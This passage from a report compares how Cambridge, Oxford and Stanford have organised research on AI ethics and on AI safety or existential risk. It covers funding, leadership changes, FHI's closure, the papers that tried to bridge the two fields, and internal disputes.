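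The balance of leadership between the centres has changed more. Cave was the institute's only director at the launch but now shares the job with Korhonen, so the heads of two centres run the institute without the head of CSER. CSER's own leadership has also had little continuity. Ó hÉigeartaigh was interim director until mid-2023, when, as CSER (2023) announced, the historian Matthew Connelly arrived from Columbia University. The university then advertised the post again for January 2025, initially for one year, with duties that included raising funds and leading the effort to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". Sonja Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki, became director in March 2025 (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Sonja Amadae*).

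Connelly's and Amadae's interests also make a partnership on AI less likely. Connelly came to Cambridge planning a history of the end of the world that covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and apocalyptic movements. Amadae works on nuclear war and collective action on climate, as well as on how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* shows that in May 2026 the university was publicising an open course on nuclear weapons under her name. The centre had also had three heads in under two years and faced doubts about its future, so it was not well placed to start large joint projects.

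### After the grant

The ten years of Leverhulme funding end this month, if counted from the launch in October 2016. In September 2026, the University of Cambridge was seeking support for the centre from donors and companies on a fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, which mentioned no replacement for the grant. The page listed partner groups at Imperial and Berkeley but no longer listed one at Oxford.

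The Leverhulme Centre remains open, though. Its entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a national directory of research bodies, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI)*, listed it as active in July 2026, with the institute as its parent. The institute announced new projects that summer, and several of the centre's staff hold university teaching posts. Teaching and separate project grants probably now pay for part of what the core grant used to cover.

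That shift could affect joint work. With a core grant, a director can pay a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher to spend a year on something neither would have proposed alone. Project grants are usually tied to a topic, so the researchers would have to find a funder interested in both fields.

### AI: Futures and Responsibility

The clearest joint programme at Cambridge is AI: Futures and Responsibility, which the Leverhulme Centre and CSER run together and Ó hÉigeartaigh leads. According to the university's page on it, the programme aims to understand which developments in AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects on society, recommend ways of shaping those effects, and get governments, companies and civil society to act on the recommendations. Its researchers have looked for neglected risk scenarios, such as malicious uses of AI, and developed new methods for exploring how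 AI might evolve. They have also written recommendations on responsible, safe and inclusive development, and advised British, European and United Nations bodies.

The AI: Futures and Responsibility programme easily meets the organisational test, since it has two parent centres and its own director. It is less clear whether it joins the two communities. Its remit is wide enough to include a biased hiring tool with long-lasting effects, and it says that it uses participatory methods, which are common in ethics research. But the only concrete example the university gives of a risk the programme has studied is malicious use, a standard safety topic. On this description, it looks like a broad safety programme housed partly in a centre that also does ethics.

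Its known funding is consistent with this. *General support of AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme*, an entry in the independent database Longterm Wiki, records a $280,000 grant in 2024 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Tallinn as the source of the money. That would pay for perhaps two or three researchers for a year. Tallinn was therefore still supporting the Cambridge work on extreme AI risks more than a decade after he co-founded CSER. The fund does not pay only for safety research. In 2025 it gave $170,000 to the Responsible AI Lab at Cornell of Angelina Wang, who works on fairness.

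The programme seems to have survived, though perhaps in a smaller form. Ó hÉigeartaigh appears in the second part of the institute's *Academic staff* list as an associate director and programme director at the Leverhulme Centre, but the list does not name his programme. The 2024 grant is the latest sign of funding for it.

### Who crossed over

The Leverhulme Centre's best-known ethics work has little to do with extreme risk. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Stephen Cave* lists three books that Cave co-edited for Oxford University Press: *AI Narratives* (2020), on the stories people tell about intelligent machines; *Imagining AI* (2023); and *Feminist AI*. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project* lists feminist AI and injustice amplified by AI alongside automated warfare and the nature of intelligence. Another group studied tools that explain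 a model's decisions and found that engineers mostly use them to debug their own models, while the people affected by the decisions seldom see them.

Some researchers did work across fields. Cave, who studies ethics and narratives, wrote one of the bridging papers with Ó hÉigeartaigh while they were running the two centres. Ó hÉigeartaigh later moved from CSER to the Leverhulme Centre and brought his research on AI risk with him. Peters spends two days a week at Imperial, where she helps engineers use the centre's ideas. She said at the launch that she had never had colleagues so respectful of one another's methods, though such praise is to be expected at a launch.

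There is much less evidence below the level of directors. A count of one year's papers by authors from both centres would be of limited help. A paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and CSER's Shahar Avin would link the two centres but not the two communities, because both researchers study extreme risks. A count by centre would also miss a paper by a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher who both work at the Leverhulme Centre. One would have to classify the authors by subject, preferably from papers they had not written together, to avoid the flaw in Roytburg and Miller's count.

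Cambridge's record of joint work depends heavily on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. They had been colleagues for years before the university created the institute, so it can't have brought them together. They also already knew each other's work well, unlike the Jussieu laboratories that gained most from sharing a building.

### The argument that the concerns are connected

By the late 2010s several people had tried to reconcile the two communities. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they unite around their common interest in AI. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019), a two-page comment, gave each side a reason to take the other's work seriously. CSER reported that the new journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* had invited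 the comment.

They advise people worried about the long term to pay attention to current problems, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could strongly affect later outcomes. For instance, if governments learn to audit hiring software, they will have inspectors and legal powers when more dangerous systems arrive. People who study current problems can in turn use long-term researchers' forecasts and work on contingencies.

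The first half of this argument is more persuasive than the second. A safety researcher who accepts the argument has a reason to care about almost any AI policy passed this year. An ethics researcher gets help with forecasting, which is useful only if the forecasts are good, and many ethics researchers doubt that they are. The argument also connects the two subjects without establishing how much of a limited budget each deserves. A critic who thinks talk of extinction draws money away from people harmed today could accept every connection and still object to creating another research post in safety.

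### Time, certainty and scale

Jess Whittlestone worked at Cave's centre when she and Carina Prunkl, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published their objection to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". One confusion they cited was in work by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had described long-term concerns as "less certain" and so mixed timing with certainty. Whittlestone, a junior colleague, had corrected the head of her centre in print, which suggests that disagreement there was fairly safe.

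Prunkl and Whittlestone also proposed treating the capability of a system and the timing of its effects as two scales, and plotted research groups on them. They put AI Now, an institute at New York University, in the corner for current systems with immediate effects, and the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford in the area for long-term effects, across all levels of capability. The Leverhulme Centre covered much more of the plot than either. They placed their own work on the medium- and long-term effects of current or moderately advanced systems, which they thought others had neglected. An example would be products that need large amounts of data and gradually change what people regard as private.

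In their account, certainty and extremity are instead reasons for choosing a subject, and they tend to conflict, because the most extreme effects are usually also the most speculative. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said he did not worry about dangerous AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He doubted that anyone could work productively on the problem yet. Someone else may expect rapid progress in AI and think preparation is urgent. A third person may believe we should help the worst-off people alive today first, and so study fairness whatever the odds of catastrophe.

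Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend that researchers say which scale they mean, state the assumptions behind their priorities and try to understand other people's. This would clear up disputes that rest on misunderstanding, such as Etzioni's reply to Bostrom, but it can't settle a dispute between people who already understand each other. Someone who prioritises the worst off and someone who prioritises preventing extinction may both state their views clearly and still favour different candidates for the same post. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that a plot can't capture such reasons, and that even placing an issue on one requires disputed assumptions. They offer no evidence that clearer language leads to more joint research.

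The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* proposes a research agenda for the neglected region of the plot. It relies on the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people can't predict a technology's effects while it is new and can't easily change them once they are visible. Looking five to fifteen years ahead might avoid both problems, because current trends would still inform the predictions and the effects would not yet be entrenched. According to the essay, existing ways of studying possible futures draw either on deep expertise or on a wide range of people, and none does both well. An institute with engineers, philosophers and social scientists in one building ought to be a good place to work on better methods, which is a more specific reason to house them together than a general hope that they will talk to each other.

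### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest setting the deeper disagreements aside. They borrow the legal idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a decision without agreeing on why it is right. Such an agreement makes sense when people are unlikely to resolve the underlying dispute soon but have an urgent practical matter to decide. Governments with very different philosophies were able to agree on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

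*Bridging the gap* has a weaker link to Cambridge than its title page suggests. Charlotte Stix was at Eindhoven, and the University of Copenhagen paid for most of Matthijs Maas's share of the work. According to the published version, Maas was at CSER only during the final stages of editing. Stix and Maas also thank Prunkl, Whittlestone and CSER's Haydn Belfield for comments. So of the three bridging papers, only the one by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh brings together researchers from the two Cambridge centres, and all three appeared before the institute existed.

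Stix and Maas argue that policymakers listen to experts who agree and treat a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups. They support this with three episodes:

- **Nanotechnology.** In the early 2000s a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature, and researchers missed a chance to involve politicians in its responsible development.
- **Genetic engineering.** In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to set common safety standards, and their open discussion informed both the public and lawmakers.
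- **Missile defence.** In the 1950s and 1960s natural and social scientists united against anti-ballistic missiles, won over American officials and kept up links with Soviet scientists. This helped prepare the treaty of 1972.

These cases show that a united group can be influential, but they are weak evidence about whether safety and ethics researchers could unite. The biologists at Asilomar shared a discipline, and the opponents of missile defence had the same goal. Neither group had to work with people who thought its main worry was a distraction. The nanotechnology dispute is a closer match, but Stix and Maas say only that the division may have contributed to the field's failure.

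Their examples from AI policy are better. Both communities have reasons to support limits on military AI and to want researchers to think harder about misuse before publishing. Both should also want policies against AI-made disinformation, since it harms people now and weakens a society's ability to deal with later crises. CSER's Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already helped write a report on that subject for the Alan Turing Institute in 2020.

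The fourth example is rules against opaque systems that steer what people see and believe. An ethics researcher may object to such systems as surveillance or manipulation. A safety researcher may fear that one generation will use them to impose its values on every later one. The two could support the same law on transparency and privacy without agreeing on which danger is greater.

Stix and Maas warn that an agreement that leaves its reasons unstated may break without warning when AI changes, because nobody has worked out when each side would stop supporting it. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome, they say, is agreement on something vague, such as that developers should act responsibly, because the two sides then stop discussing their differences without gaining a usable rule. To avoid this, Stix and Maas recommend keeping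 to concrete policies. They also acknowledge that their proposal assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the theoretical dispute won't end soon.

The larger difficulty for a university is that two researchers can't easily write a study together without agreeing what counts as evidence, though they could sign the same submission to a parliamentary committee for different reasons. Stix and Maas list differences over evidence among the sources of the divide. For example, one researcher may regard a failure in a present-day system as a small-scale preview of a future catastrophe, while another may think that extrapolation is unwarranted.

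An institute that followed their advice everywhere would end up close to compartmentalised coexistence. They don't recommend that, and they expect deeper debate to be necessary eventually. But they don't say who should start it, or how an institute should divide posts and money in the meantime.

### Dissent within existential-risk studies

The sharpest argument about values at Cambridge came from two existential-risk researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) claims that existing ways of studying existential risk are not fit for purpose and may even increase the danger.

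Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach. It defines existential risk by the loss of a vast amount of future value, and it rests on three beliefs: that one should maximise total well-being (utilitarianism), that people should use technology to transcend their biological limits (transhumanism), and that the far future matters enormously (longtermism). On this definition, humanity could survive for a million years without advanced technology and still have suffered an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object that most people don't hold these beliefs, although people in the field claim to speak for humanity as a whole. They add that the approach suits the interests of elites who are themselves contributing to the risks.

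Cremer and Kemp think the definition also affects the practical advice. If almost any sacrifice is worth making to protect a vast future, governments may use the threat to justify emergency powers. They also think researchers in the field give too little thought to stopping a dangerous technology altogether, preferring differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of which futures are desirable. They also want the field to use current methods of risk assessment, recruit more widely and make its policy recommendations more democratic.

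Readers responded to the paper under Cremer's forum post announcing it, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (EA is effective altruism). One reader thought the paper tried to do too much, made some claims without arguing for them, and ignored answers that defenders of the approach had already given. The same reader asked how a democratic process could include future generations, which is a serious problem for the proposal because people who don't exist yet can't vote. Others doubted that donors would give up control to people who didn't share their values, or that a committee could make the risky, unconventional grants that philanthropy sometimes depends on.

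Another reader thought the paper was hostile to industrial progress and pointed to the high child mortality of earlier societies. A defender replied that many places have banned government use of facial recognition without rejecting technology in general. Another defender said Cremer and Kemp did not need to refute the techno-utopian approach, because they could show that its dominance did harm even if parts of it were right. That seems a fair reading of their aim, but it doesn't answer the complaint that they left out the best opposing arguments.

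The post caused as much discussion as the paper. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had shown drafts to more than twenty reviewers, about half of whom they chose as likely sceptics, and that the published text was version 28. She reported that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication because they feared that offending effective-altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy would cost them grants. She did not know whether these fears were justified. She also said that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators.

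Several funders denied this. One said the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had predicted trouble did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and two more offered to fund similar criticism. These replies are some evidence, because they were public and the funders' later behaviour could have shown them to be false. But there may still have been pressure, since senior researchers who believe that criticism will cost them money may discourage it even if the funders would not have minded. Cremer named nobody, so outsiders can't judge how far the attempts to stop the paper went.

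Money of this kind also reached Cambridge, through Tallinn's support for AI: Futures and Responsibility, so the worry applied to CSER too. But there is no sign that CSER punished Kemp. An August 2026 copy of the Centre for Science and Policy's list still includes him as a research associate. Cremer and Kemp's chapter was republished in September 2024 in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, where it comes after *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential-risk studies by CSER's SJ Beard and the critic Émile Torres.

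Ethics researchers have for years asked the safety community whose values count, who decides and who bears the burden. Cremer and Kemp, who raised the same questions, are existential-risk researchers, and neither worked at the Leverhulme Centre. This sort of exchange may depend less on a shared institute than on whether a centre keeps researchers who dissent.

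## Oxford: the Institute for Ethics in AI and the closed Future of Humanity Institute

For just over three years, Oxford had separate institutes for existential-risk research and AI ethics in the same faculty. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *About the Institute* describes it as part of the Faculty of Philosophy. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a spokesperson who called the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) "a research centre in the Faculty of Philosophy". The ethics institute opened in February 2021, and the university closed FHI in April 2024. FHI was under a hiring freeze throughout this period, so the Oxford case doesn't show what two healthy institutes in one faculty would have done together.

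### Money and posts

Each institute was first funded by a small part of a record gift to Oxford. In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave the university more than £70 million, its largest donation until then, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A little of that money paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years. The ethics institute was funded from a £150 million gift in 2019 from Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone. That gift was mainly for a building for Oxford's humanities departments, so its size is a poor guide to the institute's budget.

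FHI's finances are better known because Anders Sandberg, who worked there from 2006 until it closed, published them in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). His figures imply an income of a little over £4 million from its main sources up to 2016. About 60% came from the Oxford Martin School, the research school that Martin paid for, and the rest from the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest the faculty had received, but FHI never spent much of it because the faculty could process few appointments and later froze them. FHI grew from three salaried researchers and a director to about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

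The Institute for Ethics in AI started with seven philosophers, according to the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*. In August 2026 the institute's *Institute team* page listed sixteen academic staff (one a research assistant), nine administrative staff and ten doctoral students. Excluding the students, it had 25 people, compared with about 40 at the Future of Humanity Institute's peak.

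The two institutes employed researchers on different terms. FHI gave people contracts of two or three years and extended about 30% of them. Its researchers did not have to teach, and Bostrom tried to protect them from the ordinary demands of academic life. The ethics institute's first director, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas, wanted nearly the opposite. In the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas* (2022), he said that the institute's members held established posts instead of relying on "soft money", meaning grants and gifts that run out. He had filled three of five planned professorships and was advertising another, based at one of the colleges. He said such posts made their holders genuine peers of Oxford's other philosophers rather than children engaged in "parallel play". He did not mention FHI, but many of its staff were in roughly the position he wanted his own staff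 to avoid.

### Joint work before the ethics institute opened

Sandberg writes that FHI grew up inside and next to the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another Oxford centre, and that the two shared offices for their first years. From 2006 to 2008 they ran the Oxford part of a European project on the ethics of improving human cognition. Sandberg later worked with Uehiro researchers on whether people should use drugs to strengthen romantic attachment. Existential-risk researchers and applied ethicists therefore shared a programme at Oxford, but its subject was human enhancement, which FHI gradually left because existential risk and AI seemed more urgent.

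FHI also did some AI ethics research. In 2020 several of its researchers presented the "windfall clause", a proposal for spreading the benefits of advanced AI widely, at AIES, one of the two main ethics conferences. In 2021 Carina Prunkl, who co-wrote the critique of "near-term" and "long-term", published a paper on requiring AI researchers to consider the broader impacts of their work. Her co-authors included Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's governance team, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had spent time at FHI and later led alignment work at OpenAI. Few Oxford papers meet the test of co-authorship across the divide so clearly, and this one came out of FHI's network when the ethics institute had only just opened.

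FHI had some contact with the people planning the new institute. Oxford Podcasts' *Carina Prunkl* lists a talk that Prunkl and Dafoe gave in the university's Ethics in AI seminar in January 2020, a year before the institute opened. This contact might have led to a partnership if FHI had not declined.

### How the Future of Humanity Institute closed

According to the farewell statement on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) website, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Ough gives a largely similar account, but he attributes the hiring freeze to the university and adds that FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions.

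Dafoe's team, by then FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 FHI's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size. Lewis Hammond, one of the last researchers there, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him he would have to hand back his computer.

Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. In a statement to Ough, the university said that it regularly considers how best to organise research, and that it decided on the closure after doing so. It also praised FHI's contribution to an "emerging field" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the university told him it did not have the operational capacity to manage FHI. This is second-hand, but Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted it.

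FHI's staff blame bureaucracy for its closure. The farewell statement mentions "administrative headwinds" within the faculty, and Sandberg describes a gradual suffocation. He says it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also says that FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, a serious handicap for an interdisciplinary institute.

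Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly at fault. He writes that it put too little effort into university politics and several times badly misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. Ough's reporting supports this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was FHI's administrator before he helped build the two Cambridge centres, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's email. They once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card and left the faculty to pay the bill.

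Some of the disputes were more serious. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. He wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and the letter eventually reached the faculty. FHI also got Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received.

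These accounts come mostly from FHI's side. Sandberg warns that his history is not unbiased. Ough is independent of FHI, but most of the people he quotes by name had worked there, and he discloses that his magazine, *Asterisk*, receives money from Open Philanthropy. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment. The freeze, the friction and the closure are well documented, but the faculty's reasoning is not.

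Much of what people say about motives is therefore conjecture. Every former FHI employee Ough interviewed thought the freezes and other restrictions were meant to throttle the institute. Some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging a plan to move FHI to the Faculty of Physics. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared FHI's last building, suspected personal grudges. These people knew the institutions well and may be right, but Ough cites no document that confirms their suspicions.

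Two scandals damaged FHI's reputation and may have made it easier to close, but no one has shown that they did. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a 1996 email in which he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, so he released it himself with an apology. The university suspended and investigated him, then concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. A few months later the faculty decided to let the contracts lapse. Bostrom says the university told him that this decision was unrelated to the email. The other scandal was the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective-altruist causes whose business collapsed in late 2022. Neither scandal can have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email came to light.

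### Did disagreement over existential risk play a part?

The university's statements and the accounts by Sandberg and Ough do not show that the university closed FHI because of its views on existential risk. The philosopher Émile Torres had attacked FHI's work as "eugenics on steroids". Cherwell put the phrase in its headline but did not claim in the article that the university acted on such criticism.

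The closest thing to an intellectual dispute in Ough's account is a disagreement over what counts as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic in another department had the impression that the philosophers did not think much of FHI. If so, the reason could equally have been its AI research, its work on space colonisation or its staff's lack of interest in the usual journals.

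The Global Priorities Institute, which was in the same faculty as FHI, outlasted it. The institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* gives human extinction as a paradigm example of the risks it studies. Ough calls the institute less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". If the faculty had objected to the subject itself, it would have had a reason to close both, so FHI's methods and management probably mattered more to its closure than its topic did. This is weak evidence, though, because it is only one comparison and the two institutes differed in many ways.

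The university's reported lack of capacity also deserves some scepticism, since the same faculty was recruiting professors for the ethics institute while FHI could not hire. But Oxford appoints professors routinely, whereas FHI wanted things that the university found awkward. For example, FHI's Jan Kulveit was offered philanthropic money to extend his Covid-19 forecasts to the whole world. He would have spent some of it on software engineers from outside the university, and accepting the grant proved too difficult. The capacity problem may well have been real, and the faculty may also have preferred to use the capacity it had for the ethics institute.

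### What the ethics institute has done about catastrophic risk

Countries at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 signed a declaration that covered human rights and development goals as well as catastrophes. Afterwards, in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, Tasioulas said he hoped this was an admission that the "doomster 'existential risk' framing" was too narrow and perhaps deeply misleading. He also wondered whether it had only ever been a public-relations move.

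He took some large risks seriously. In the 2022 interview he warned against philosophical speculation that leaves "the orbit of the feasible", but he also spoke of AI alongside "other existential challenges" such as climate change and nuclear proliferation. According to a University of Oxford profile, he had real fears about AI in warfare and more immediate ones about human dignity and democracy. He seems to object to speculative arguments and to letting extinction define the agenda, and a safety researcher could debate both points with him.

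The University of Oxford's *Is the existential threat of AI overhyped?* lists the speakers at a public event at Jesus College, which OxTalks dates to 21 November 2023. Tasioulas and his colleague Caroline Green were on the panel with Helen Margetts, a political scientist, and Jakob Foerster, an engineering professor. Nobody from FHI was on it, although FHI had done most to establish existential risk as a subject. FHI was still part of Tasioulas's own faculty, and Bostrom had returned to work that August. The organisers may have invited someone from FHI who declined.

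A lecture in February 2025 came closer to a real exchange. Tasioulas hosted Stuart Russell, a leading safety researcher at Berkeley, for a talk that the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Colloquium* announced under the title of provably beneficial AI. Russell's proposal, "assistance games", has a machine try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are. The uncertainty gives it a reason to ask people what they want and to accept correction. Tasioulas (2022) had argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* against an ethics of AI that aims to maximise the satisfaction of preferences, because it misses much of what matters in ethics. If he is right, a machine could do what Russell wants and still aim at the wrong thing. A philosopher and a computer scientist could write a good joint paper on this substantive disagreement about alignment, although the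 lecture doesn't commit either man to writing one.

Edward Harcourt, also a philosopher, has since become the institute's director. He studies how human values can shape AI and what is distinctive about human beings. He also chairs a panel discussion for another body he helps to run. According to the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Is AI a threat?*, the panel considers the most serious risk that AI poses to humanity. The speakers include the ethicist Shannon Vallor and Priyanka Suresh, a data scientist in AI safety at Google DeepMind.

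The institute's official mission includes "issues of safety and governance", but its appointments have mostly been in other areas. The staff study subjects such as privacy, criminal justice, domestic work, health care and trust. Emma Curran's work comes nearest to existential risk. She studies how to distribute risk and what we owe to people in the far future, a question central to longtermism. David Thorstad, a philosopher known for criticising longtermism, was a visiting fellow in the summer term of 2026. None of the thesis topics on the staff list mentions extinction or loss of control.

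The institute has been weaker on the technical side. An earlier staff list from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy names the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer as the institute's head of technical AI engagement, but he was no longer on the institute's own list in August 2026. Computer scientists still work there, notably Nigel Shadbolt, who helped found the institute and leads its research on human-centred AI. The institute has people who can assess the moral arguments about existential risk, but no visible group working on how to control advanced AI systems.

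Seth Lazar, a distinguished research fellow of the institute, has taken up catastrophic risk directly through his MINT Lab at the Australian National University. The lab's *University of Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI* records his fellowship and a visit to the institute in early 2023. Its *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a one-day colloquium the lab held in Australia on how seriously to take catastrophic AI risk and how to weigh it against more predictable harms. Tasioulas and FHI differed on these questions.

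### Prunkl's path between the two institutes

Prunkl is the clearest example of someone who worked at both institutes. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Carina Prunkl* describes her as a senior research scholar at FHI working on the ethics and governance of AI. She trained in physics and philosophy and became interested in AI through the question of whether machines could be conscious. She then decided that AI's effects on society were more urgent and neglected.

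Carina Prunkl later became a research fellow at the ethics institute and then an assistant professor at Utrecht University, where her subjects included algorithmic fairness and autonomy (Utrecht University, *Dr. Carina Prunkl*). On her website, under *About me*, she lists a post at the French research institute Inria and a senior research fellowship at the Oxford ethics institute. She also describes herself as lead writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI.

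She studied ethics while still at FHI and worked on safety after joining the ethics institute, whereas many researchers making such a move would drop one subject for the other. FHI's closure probably doesn't explain her move, because Tasioulas was already naming her in 2022 among the young Oxford researchers who made him hopeful about the field. FHI's hiring freeze may have given her a reason to leave, but her combination of interests clearly predates the ethics institute.

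Her present link to Oxford may be fairly loose. She appears on the August 2026 staff list only as a collaborator on a project about children's agency in the age of AI. None of the other former FHI researchers whose later careers Ough describes joined the ethics institute. Sandberg went to the Mimir Center, a new centre for research on the long-term future, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Toby Ord, who wrote a popular book on existential risk while at FHI, stayed in Oxford but moved to the Martin School.

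### Where the work sits in 2026

Research on FHI's subject has thus returned to the school that first paid for it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative aims to anticipate and reduce "lasting risks from AI", according to its *About* page. Its two directors are Robert Trager, who studies international relations, and Michael Osborne, who specialises in machine learning. In April 2026 the initiative listed Ord as a senior researcher, Ben Garfinkel (another former FHI researcher) as a postdoctoral researcher, and Dafoe as a visiting fellow. The list had about sixty names, but most were affiliates, students or visitors, so its length does not show that the initiative is larger than FHI was.

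FHI prized unusual ideas about the distant future, whereas the initiative concentrates on rules for systems that companies are building now. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* says that people affiliated with the initiative hold senior roles at the European Union's AI Office and the British government's AI safety institute. The initiative also held a meeting in New Delhi before India's AI summit in 2026. This policy work should in principle be easier to share with an ethics institute, whose own mission includes governance and regulation.

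There is little sign so far that the initiative and the ethics institute collaborate. The initiative's staff list for April 2026 and the institute's for August have no names in common. The initiative's report *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) has 29 authors, none of whom is on the institute's list. There may still be some collaboration, because staff lists and one report can't show a shared seminar, a jointly supervised student or a small grant. A joint programme or a shared professorship would be harder to overlook.

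Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI shares appointments with other parts of the university, but has no visible one with the Martin School's researchers on catastrophic risk. Ekaterina Hertog, who studies the sociology of families and digital technology, holds a joint post in the ethics institute and the Oxford Internet Institute. Ignacio Cofone, who studies how the law should deal with harm from AI, is a professor in both the ethics institute and the Faculty of Law.

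## Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has far more members than the Oxford ethics institute or the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge, but most of its leading members have their main job elsewhere in the university. According to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, HAI was founded in 2019 with the mission to "advance AI research, education, policy and practice to improve the human condition". That mission covers safety and ethics research, but also surgical robots, dengue maps and labour economics, so HAI's size doesn't indicate how much safety or ethics research it does.

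### People, centres and money

The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Chris Manning and James Landay founded HAI with the philosopher John Etchemendy, a former provost of Stanford. Li is best known for ImageNet, a database of labelled pictures that helped start the current era of machine learning. In early 2025 she and Etchemendy were still co-directors, but Li was on leave and Landay was acting co-director, according to Stanford HAI's *Leadership*.

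In May 2026, HAI absorbed the university's data science initiative and Landay took charge of the combined institute, according to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026). Li kept the title of founding director, became an adviser to Stanford's president and now co-chairs HAI's advisory council. In September, the chip maker AMD announced that it would buy World Labs, a company Li co-founded, for $8.2 billion in shares and make her its chief scientist, according to *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Her recent statements about AI risk therefore come from someone with a large stake in the industry as well as a Stanford chair.

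The merger probably shifted HAI's focus towards the natural sciences. It brought in a computing cluster and research centres for astrophysics, neuroscience and sustainability. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), Landay said he wanted teams of 20 to 30 people, with professional engineers and programme managers alongside the academics. A team that size could easily include an ethicist and an alignment researcher, but his examples of problems for the merged institute were health care, the formation of the cosmos and education.

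HAI has a network of more than 400 scholars, so two members may never have met. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* listed 27 professors and other scholars who served as directors, associate directors or senior fellows, all of whom held another Stanford post. They include Mykel Kochenderfer, an aeronautics professor who works on safe automated decisions, and Rob Reich, a political philosopher who studies the ethics of technology and has pushed for a code of conduct for AI developers. When HAI announced an earlier group of senior fellows, Landay listed AI safety among their fields. Both subjects are thus represented near the top of the institute, unlike at the Oxford ethics institute.

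HAI also has some power over hiring. It has recruited junior and senior faculty, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi holds a chair that carries its name. A permanent chair is probably its best way to bring in someone who works on both existential risk and AI ethics, because that person would not need to find a new grant every two years. On a smaller scale, fellowships can also help by paying a young researcher to belong to two units at once. HAI's centres study foundation models (large models that people adapt to many uses), the digital economy, the science of intelligence, and technology that helps older people live at home. Only the foundation-models centre has an obvious reason to employ people from both communities.

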